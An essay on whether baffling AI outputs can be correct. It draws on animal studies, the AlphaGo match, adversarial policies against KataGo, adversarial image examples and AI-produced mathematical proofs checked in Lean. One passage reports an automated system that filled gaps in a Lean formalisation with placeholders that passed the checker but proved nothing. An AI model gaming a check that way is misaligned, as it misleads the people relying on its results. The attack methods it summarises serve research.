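In *"Unwilling" versus "unable"*, Call, Hare, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) tested how chimpanzees reacted when a person failed to give them food. Sometimes the person was unwilling and, for example, held out a grape and then pulled it back. At other times the person was willing but unable, and clumsily dropped it. The chimpanzees got nothing in either case, so if they cared only about results, they should have behaved the same way both times. Instead, without any training, they left earlier when the person was unwilling, and showed more behavior typical of impatient chimpanzees before leaving. Phillips, Barnes, Mahajan and colleagues (2009) found that capuchin monkeys also left sooner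 when the person seemed unwilling, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the human hands with rods that made the same movements.

These animals may have no concept of an intention and may only have learned which hand movements tend to come before food. Even so, they responded to the immediate goal of the action, which the goldfish in Vinge's story could not do.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, tested whether apes can tell the useful steps of a procedure from the useless ones. Young wild-born chimpanzees or children aged three and four watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The person first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing because a barrier separated that hole from the reward, and then used it to get the reward out through an opening at the front. Some boxes were opaque,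 which hid the barrier, and others were transparent.

The chimpanzees copied all the steps with the opaque box but mostly skipped the useless ones with the transparent box. The children copied every step with both boxes, even when they could see that the first steps had no effect.

The chimpanzees correctly left out the steps that contributed nothing to getting the reward. But the experimenters had included those steps to find out whether chimpanzees would copy them. The chimpanzees could see through the clear plastic which actions served the nearer goal, but they could not have discovered the scientific purpose of the demonstration by looking at the box. This is the best experimental support for the first premise of the comparison, and it comes from animals that understood a good deal of what they saw.

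Apes also seem to have some sense that an odd method can have a reason. In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* (Buttelmann, Carpenter, Call and colleagues, 2007), chimpanzees with long experience of people watched a man operate six devices in strange ways, such as pressing them with his forehead. In some trials his hands were full, which explained why he didn't use them, and in others they were free. The chimpanzees copied the strange method more often when his hands had been free, as human infants do in similar tests. They seem to have treated the method as possibly worthwhile when he chose it over an easier one for no visible reason.

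Human children copy much more of what they see people do. In *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* (Clay and Tennie, 2018), 77 children and 46 bonobos watched a person make pointless gestures over a small box before opening it. Most of the children copied at least some of the gestures, and none of the bonobos did.

Copying was a waste of effort in this experiment, but it can be wise in ordinary life. Some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, soaking and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. Someone who skipped the steps with no visible effect would still get rid of the bitter taste, but might slowly poison their family over years. Copying without understanding is wise here because generations of people have eaten manioc prepared this way and lived. A stranger with an equally elaborate recipe but no such history would deserve less trust.

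### A step that happens once

Critics of the comparison say that people differ from goldfish, ants and chimpanzees in a way that makes the second premise doubtful. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that modern humans have two things that chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, which lets people build and share theories, and technology that each generation improves. He calls this difference a step from zero to one and says it cannot happen again. For example, astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A superior mind could improve those predictions slightly, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

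Vinding adds that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened long after their lineages split. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as people do now, but lacked a culture that could teach it. If so, the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer comes only partly from their brains, and it is misleading to picture AI as the next in a series of better brains.

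Hanson (1998) made a related point in *Incomprehensible Minds*, arguing that the image of a superintelligence as far above us as we are above ants would imply "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". People already have concepts for describing and comparing the minds of humans, animals and computers, and can use them to imagine many kinds of mind that do not yet exist. Hanson accepted that the details would be hard to foresee, but he expected predictions to become less clear gradually and saw no reason to expect a point beyond which people could understand nothing. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. People are capable of it, so the goldfish's failure is a poor guide to whether people would fail too.

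Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on the extreme case of a whole solar system turned into a single computer. Naam says he could still use physics to calculate how much it could compute and how long messages between two such machines would take, and game theory and evolutionary theory to describe the competition inside it. Chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of human politics.

I find the critics convincing against "completely unknowable".

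Physics, economics and game theory would still apply to a system far more capable than any person, so people could use them to understand something about it. But general principles may not explain particular acts. Naam's calculation gives the size of the solar-system computer but not what it is computing. Kasparov's team likewise had a general knowledge of chess that did not explain the 200-move win. The argument from opacity is about particular outputs, and the critics' general knowledge is less help in explaining those.

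The historical evidence on the rest is mixed. A scholar in 1600 also had general theories, including the four elements and the four humours, and could have argued just as confidently that they covered whatever came later. He would have been wrong, which is a reason to doubt that today's concepts cover everything important. But he could have learned the missing science, like the reader baffled by the sketch of an air conditioner, so his case resembles Mark Twain's rather than the goldfish's. It supports the claim that people lack concepts they will one day need, but not the claim that they could never acquire them.

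The point about zero and one is weaker than it looks. Language could arise from nothing only once, but that does not mean nothing else can arise. Before language existed, no creature could have named it as missing, and people might be in the same position with some further ability. This reply only keeps the possibility open, and anyone who claims that such an ability is likely needs other evidence.

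Conitzer doubts that everything significant lies within human reach, and points out that a century after the development of quantum physics, people have made little progress towards a good intuitive grasp of it. But the example also weakens the comparison with animals. Physicists have no intuitive picture of what happens to an electron, but they can calculate its behaviour with great precision and design electronics around it, whereas an ant doesn't have even a partial theory of antifungal drugs.

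Vinding also uses chess to question how much room there is above human ability. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Vinding grants that chess is a limited game. Elo points also measure how often a player wins, and a small gap in results can go with a large gap in understanding. For example, the moves in the long endgame tables are perfect by definition, but the best players in the world cannot explain them.

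### Observers who built what they are watching

People design neural networks, choose their training data and run them on machines they control. They can record every activation, repeat an input with one word changed and compare the results. Ants did not design humans, and no animal has ever had this kind of access to a human.

A language model learns largely from text that people wrote, which is full of human concepts, goals and ways of arguing. It would be surprising if the model used none of them. The model can also answer questions in the observer's own language, whereas the humans in Conitzer's story could tell the ants little beyond the location of food and predators.

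Because of these differences, the animal comparison poorly describes today's language models as a whole, but parts of a model could still use methods unfamiliar to people. Training a model to predict human text rewards any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns no human writer has noticed. Developers also train some models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, and a model can earn that reward with a method people don't use. Networks that learn from protein structures or board games may not learn from human text at all.

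### Choosing the animal

The comparison's implications depend on which observer is chosen. Explaining human activity to an ant is hopeless, a chimpanzee can follow people's nearer goals but misses the larger ones, and Mark Twain would need only a couple of days of explanation. In the 1998 email debate, Vinge put the coming change at about the size of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)", two animals that differ greatly in what they can follow. The comparison doesn't show which of these observers people would resemble, so anyone who uses it has to decide that beforehand, on other grounds.

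The comparison shows that conduct can have a point even when an observer cannot find one. A dog cannot see why its owner fills in a tax return, but the owner has a reason. This example is enough to support the claim, made in the argument from opacity, that outputs *can* look wrong and be right.

How often a baffling thing has a purpose depends on how much of the surroundings is the work of an intelligent being. A dog in a house full of people sees many baffling things, and most of them have a purpose. A dog in a forest may be just as baffled by creaking branches and shifting fog, but hardly any of what it sees has a purpose. Neither dog can tell from its own bafflement how much of what surrounds it is the work of an intelligent being. With a neural network, people have to learn this from the outputs they can check.

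## How to read an output that looks wrong

An output can look right or wrong to the people who see it, and it can be right or wrong. That makes four cases:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It looks right | A calculator gives 56 for 7 × 8 | A proof contains a slip that its readers overlook |
| It looks wrong | A quiet rook move forces mate in 254 | An image classifier labels a pattern of wavy lines "starfish" |

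We need a definition of "right" that does not depend on how the output looks. A chess move is right if it preserves a winning position, and a label is right if the picture contains what the label names.

Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) describes how Jeff Clune and two colleagues made images that meant nothing to people but that a network of the time classified with at least 99.6% confidence. The network labeled wavy lines a starfish, and nobody has found a sense in which that label was correct.

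A person baffled by an output knows that it belongs in the bottom row of the table. The argument from opacity includes the true claim that some outputs in that row are right. But to decide what to do with a particular output, the person needs to know how often baffling outputs from this kind of system are right.

### Deep Blue and its random twin

Arbital illustrates the problem by comparing two chess programs. Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down how likely she thinks every legal move is. Now suppose she faces RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. If she gives a bishop move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

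A chess player makes the same forecast of the next move whether she faces Deep Blue or RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities in her forecast, but she expects different results. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves. If she knows so little that she gives each of them 5%, her forecast is still well calibrated, since on average one in twenty of the moves she rates at 5% will be played. RandomBlue then plays completely random chess and loses to almost anyone, while Deep Blue still beats her.

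Suppose each opponent plays a move that she gave only a 1% chance. This is bad news if the opponent is Deep Blue, which plays the move it estimates to be best. It rated the surprising move above every move she thought more likely, so the move is probably better than she realised, or the others are worse. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked one that she rated low for good reason, and she can expect to win sooner than she thought.

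She cannot see this difference on the board, because the two moves are identical. Vinge's principle doesn't help either, because she can't predict RandomBlue's moves any better than Deep Blue's. If both programs played from behind a curtain, she could tell them apart only by the results of their games.

### Agents whose errors nobody can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to some person and within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". If a player is efficient in this sense, that person can safely read a surprising move as a strong one.

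An efficient agent may be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody can say beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct itself. Its choices also serve its own goals at least as well as any plan an observer can think of. If the observer thinks of a plan that seems better, they have missed either a flaw in that plan or an advantage of the agent's.

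An agent is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict its errors. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur might notice that the 1985 engine moved its queen more often than winning required. He could predict that error, so the engine was not efficient relative to him. He would find no such habit in the 2015 engine, and if one of its moves surprised him, he should conclude that he had missed something. A grandmaster with hours to think could not assume the same, because Arbital says that not every odd-looking move by the best engines of the time was secretly clever, though engines have improved since then.

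According to the entry, there was no known agent whose choices were efficient relative to people in general, except in very limited domains. One reader commented that when Google Maps directions seem stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are.

The definition describes what a trustworthy record would look like, but people still need such a record before they can call a system efficient. Being expensive or hard to understand doesn't make a system efficient.

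### A worked example

Suppose that game-playing systems are either strong or weak. In this invented example, 2% of a strong system's moves look strange to experts, and 90% of those strange moves are good. For a weak system, 20% of moves look strange, and only 5% of those are good.

An observer who is 95% sure that a system is strong can picture 10,000 moves, 9,500 of them from strong systems and 500 from weak ones. The strong systems produce 190 strange moves, of which 171 are good. The weak systems produce 100 strange moves, of which 5 are good. Of the 290 strange moves, 176 are good, or about 61%.

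A second observer is only 50% sure that the system is strong. In her 10,000 moves, the strong systems make 100 strange moves, of which 90 are good, and the weak systems make 1,000 strange moves, of which 50 are good. For her, the chance that a strange move is good is 140 in 1,100, or about 13%.

In general, if p is the probability beforehand that the system is strong,

P(good | strange) = [0.9 × 0.02p + 0.05 × 0.20(1 − p)] / [0.02p + 0.20(1 − p)]

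| Probability beforehand that the system is strong | Chance that a strange move is good |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% |

Both observers see the same move and find it equally baffling. They reach different answers because they started with different values of p, and the main way to set p well is to look at the system's past performance. The formula leaves out whether anyone can follow the system's workings, because strong and weak networks are about equally opaque.

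The strange move is also evidence about the system. Only 190 of the first observer's 290 strange moves came from strong systems, so after seeing one she should lower her confidence that the system is strong from 95% to about 66%.

This drop depends on her being an expert, because strong systems seldom confuse experts. A beginner finds many moves strange, no matter who plays them. If strong and weak systems confused him equally often, he could not use his confusion to judge which kind he was watching.

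### Move 37

The best-known output that looked wrong and was probably right comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually play on the third or fourth. One professional commentator called the move very strange, and his colleague thought it was a mistake.

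One of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned to predict the moves of strong human players, gave the fifth-line move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations and estimated who would win from each, and the move came out ahead in this search.

AlphaGo's record gave observers reason to take the move seriously. Its makers had reported in *Nature* that it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui. It had also just won the first game against Lee. Fan Hui, who was watching the second game, soon came to admire how the move worked with the stones already on the board. AlphaGo won that game too, but it played more than two hundred moves, so the win is weak evidence about any one of them. AlphaGo's record and the later judgement of experts are stronger evidence.

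Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, although the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply about eight moves later. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked senseless to the commentators and were bad. Lee won the game, his only win of the match. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's odd moves were deep would have been wrong about these.

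### Blunders by superhuman programs

AlphaGo's collapse was accidental, but researchers later caused such collapses on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised in 2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program. They left KataGo's weights unchanged and trained a second program only to beat it. This second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

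The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo protected the ring too late and lost all of it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games.

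KataGo's moves in these games were the blunders they appeared to be. They served no deeper plan, because each player's only aim in Go is a better final score.

The weakness has been difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: extra training on positions that people had built to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program in most games. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

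Before 2022, KataGo's record would have justified far more than 95% confidence that it was strong. But in these games, its strange moves were usually bad. The record came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, so it gave little information about positions that such opponents rarely create. The p in the formula is therefore a judgement about a system in a particular kind of situation. A baffling output from ordinary use also deserves more benefit of the doubt than one that somebody found by searching for failures.

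### Training labels that looked wrong

Researchers have shown that an image classifier's apparent errors can contain real information, even though the obvious explanation for them is a defect in the network. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Nautilus shows an early one, in which a network classified a dog as an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels.

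Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They began with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took each training photograph and picked another class for it at random.
2. They changed the pixels slightly, until an ordinary trained classifier assigned the photograph to that class.
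3. They labelled the photograph with that class. A picture that any person would call a dog might now have the label "truck".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. They tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The training set would look like a collection of mistakes to a person, who would expect a classifier trained on it to do no better than guessing, which gives 10%. The new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary classifier.

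In a second version, the researchers shifted every label to the next class, so every dog was labeled "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7%. On a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, classifiers trained on the first and second versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

The small changes to the pixels must therefore have contained patterns that appear with frogs in real photographs, though people don't see them. The first classifier had learned those patterns because they helped it classify correctly. The researchers called them "non-robust features", since a slight change to the pixels can add or remove them.

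This supports the second step of the argument from opacity, that a network may use methods that people lack. It gives less support to the third step, that outputs can look wrong and be right, because a photograph of a dog with the label "frog" is still a photograph of a dog. The network applied a pattern that works on ordinary photographs to one where it didn't work. Not every adversarial example contains such a pattern. Later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran replied with a method for making what he called "just bugs", examples that fooled a network but from which a new classifier learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

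Ilyas and colleagues reached their result by training a classifier on the strange pictures, rather than looking harder at them, and counting its correct answers on photographs with undisputed labels.

### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Some outputs are much easier to check than to find. Most people would take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. But anyone can check a proposed answer of 83 and 97 by multiplying them, whether the answer came from a mathematician or a network.

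A useful check must test the property that matters. In 2012, a program that marked essays for the Educational Testing Service, an American exam company, gave a perfect score to deliberate nonsense, according to Nautilus. The essay had long words and tidy sentences but no argument.

The check should also be unlikely to repeat the output's errors. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed an unrelated phone app at Clune's wavy lines, and it also identified them as a starfish. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had already found that an image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs or training data. Agreement between two networks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is too, because the second network's verdict also has to be checked. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, the mathematician Melissa Lee reports that when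 she asked the chatbot GPT-5.6 Sol about a result from another OpenAI model, it called the result a serious hallucination.

Mathematics offers the strictest checks, and they have confirmed an answer that experts had expected to be wrong. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an upper limit. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that experts believed him for eighty years, until OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found arrangements of points that exceed the limit. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and restated it in more familiar terms.

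### What a computer-checked proof settles

Experts cannot check every proof that a machine writes, so mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A draft may mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", but a finished proof must not contain any gaps or extra axioms. If the finished proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the proof looks to people, unless the checker has a fault.

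The check doesn't establish that the statement in the file is the one people care about. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. A file can therefore contain a valid proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, even though this is false in ordinary arithmetic.

A file can also pass because it assumes the difficult part. Park describes two attempts to put the 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. An automated system replaced the missing background theory with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a version, but only by openly listing the two deepest results it needed as unproven assumptions. That version shows that the conclusion follows *if* those results hold.

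A third difficulty is that a successful Lean check does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example using the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof in which they factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor can be negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the ones in the written proof.

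### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same difficulty affects one of the most famous results an AI system has produced. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem in parallel and reached the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s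 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution the same day.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean file and found that they do not match. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean file needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The paper sums terms of about 1/r³ over all the points of a two-dimensional grid, where r is the distance from the centre. The number of points at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like a sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean file uses 1/r⁴ instead, which requires the extra derivative. At another step, the paper and the file prove different bounds by different arguments.

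The paper may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim either way. The Lean file shows that the theorem is true, but people cannot use it to check each step of the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the file does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who want to know *why* the flow breaks down will mostly read the paper, which still needs ordinary review.

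Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into Lean requires, is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop, and no computer program can solve it in every case. But this result rules out only a method that works for all texts. People can still compare one paper with one file, as the three of them did, slowly and by hand.

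### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of results, that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this last claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

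According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Hardly anyone could have read the other 719 within a day, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of the overall error rate.

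Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and authors had corrected further manuscripts whose errors undermined their conclusions. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expected some proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

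Experts disagreed about how the manuscripts looked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. A senior colleague of Lee's found the paper on one of his favourite problems so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

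That is a sensible rule for an editor with a crowded inbox. Most unreadable proofs of famous conjectures come from people who are mistaken, so p is low. But p is higher for this model because some of its results have passed a strict check. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much higher, because the company has not published the thousands of problems on which the model failed. The successes alone are a poor guide to how often the model is right when it presents a proof. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures.

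Some results cannot be checked yet. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had settled part of another Clay prize problem, about whether the theory behind much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### A checked proof that nobody understands

In November 2026, mathematicians received a proof that had passed a stricter check than most proofs do, but that no one could yet explain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking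 language. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported at the time that Lean could not confirm that the statement in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, and that reviewing it might take weeks.

The checks took a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's file matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Separate proof checkers then confirmed the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) also reports that the bodies behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement and the proof on 21 November. Alpöge also claims a more general theorem, but the endorsement covers only the classical hypothesis.

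The comparison was possible because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in the refereed paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They had no stake in Alpöge's proof, so nobody could suspect them of adjusting the statement to fit it. For a new or obscure theorem, there may be no such statement, and people then have to examine the one that comes with the proof.

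Why the hypothesis is true remains an open question. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human yet fully understands it. Another of OpenAI's October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, is less certain. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that reviewers had not yet confirmed the proof. In the summary, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that the result has simplified his own work but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

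Mathematicians lose something when they have a proof without an explanation. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says in the same report that the purpose of mathematics was never only to prove results, but also to build structures and understand them. Park, who argues for more public funding of mathematics, makes a similar point about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture: other mathematicians could build on it only after experts had simplified and improved the machine's argument. A few weeks without anyone understanding 17 million lines of code is poor evidence that nobody ever will.

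The Riemann proof is important to the argument from opacity because nobody can follow it from beginning to end, yet there is excellent reason to believe it is correct. People can check whether an output is right without understanding it, at least in fields where a tool like Lean exists. No such check exists for a company's strategy or a city plan, so people have to judge these by their results, which may take years to appear.

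### "It may be cleverer than you"

Saying that a system may be cleverer than its critic doesn't help us tell whether a strange output is correct, because this defence fits correct and incorrect outputs equally well. It could be made for any output, including the wavy starfish, RandomBlue's worst moves and the label that a network with random weights gives to a photograph.

The reply that the system "may be cleverer than you" can still be reasonable if the system has a good record in the relevant kind of situation, but it gets weaker each time the defender uses it. In the illustrative example, the observer starts out 95% sure that the system is strong. After one strange move that nobody can check, her confidence falls to 66%. After a second, it falls to 16%, assuming that each move is independent evidence. The chance that the second move is good is then only about 19%.

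Of the 290 strange moves, 176 are good, and 171 of those come from strong systems, so if the observer checks the first move and finds that it is good, her confidence that the system is strong rises to 97%. Of the 114 bad moves, only 19 come from strong systems, so if the move turns out to be bad, her confidence drops to 17%. The defender should therefore say in advance what would count against the output. The observer can test "this move will help it win" by watching the rest of the game, but she has no way to test "this move is good in a way that you will never be able to detect".

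Some errors don't need this kind of weighing. If a system adds up a restaurant bill incorrectly, no hidden intelligence can make the total right, because the diners know what makes a total correct and can check it themselves. The system might have had a reason to give the wrong figure, such as an instruction to cheat the diners. The output would then be a clever fraud, but the total would still be wrong.

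Rejecting every output that looks wrong also leads to mistakes. Mathematicians who trusted their intuition about the unit distance problem were wrong for eighty years, and an editor who rejects every unreadable manuscript will eventually reject a correct proof. How much effort a strange output deserves depends on the system's record, the time and risk involved in checking the output, and the consequences of a mistake. A reader can check a finished Lean file by running it on a computer, but testing a baffling drug on patients takes years and may harm them, so the system that proposed the drug needs a much better record before anyone tests it.

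## How different computations can produce the same behaviour

We can check that an answer is right without learning how a system reached it. Two systems may give the same answers through different processes, and may then give different answers once conditions change. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

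### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, showed visitors a horse called Hans that tapped out answers with its hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. He also answered other people's questions, so a secret code with his owner seemed unlikely.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes several series of tests on the horse. In one, he held up cards with numbers on them, alternating between cards the questioner could see and cards only Hans could see, so that fatigue or nervousness could not explain the failures. In another, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered a second, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number. In a third, Hans wore large blinders, and the questioner stood either in or out of the horse's view.

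| Task | Correct in the favourable condition | Correct in the unfavourable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Questioner knew it: 98% of 42 tests | Questioner did not: 8% of 49 tests |
| Adding two numbers | Questioners knew the sum: 29 of 31 | They did not: 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number in blinders | Hans saw the questioner: 89% of 56 tests | Hans did not: 6% of 35 tests |

Pfungst then found that Hans was watching the questioners' movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and the horse began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could get whatever response he wanted from Hans by making these movements on purpose.

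The explanations that Hans can add and that he watches the questioner predict the same taps whenever the questioner knows the answer and is in view, so no number of ordinary demonstrations could distinguish them. Pfungst distinguished them using only the horse's behaviour, by finding conditions in which their predictions differ. Careless experiments had misled earlier observers. The blinders von Osten put on Hans were too small, and he counted doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

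Pfungst's results rule out arithmetic, but they show little about what went on in the horse between the questioner's jerk of the head and the last tap.

### A table that could hold a conversation

Pfungst's method needs two explanations that disagree somewhere. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave like an intelligent being throughout a test of a given length, whatever anyone said to it. His target was a definition based on Alan Turing's famous test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument of Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, runs roughly as follows:

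1. Suppose that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party types.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
3. A large team with unlimited time could therefore list every one in which a given party's replies are all sensible.
4. A simple machine could use this list to reply sensibly to anything. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
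5. The machine is not intelligent. Somebody on the team thought of every reply, and the machine only finds it.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block supports the fifth step with a story about a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones has white against one and black against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so his games are not evidence of his own ability. Playing only one grandmaster would expose him, much as Hans was exposed when his questioner couldn't see the card, but no question would expose Block's machine within its hour.

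Some critics deny that the machine's behaviour would be so perfect. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its use of language shows this, rather than its inner workings. Questions about recent news would be an obvious test, since the team wrote every reply beforehand. Block answers that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

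The list would also be absurdly long. Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a conversation of only 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, but leaving out the nonsense doesn't help much, because the machine must have a reply to anything the judge types. Block describes a smaller version that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the words, that version still needs about 20,000⁵⁰, or 10²¹⁵, entries. For an hour-long test with full sentences, Block quotes an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

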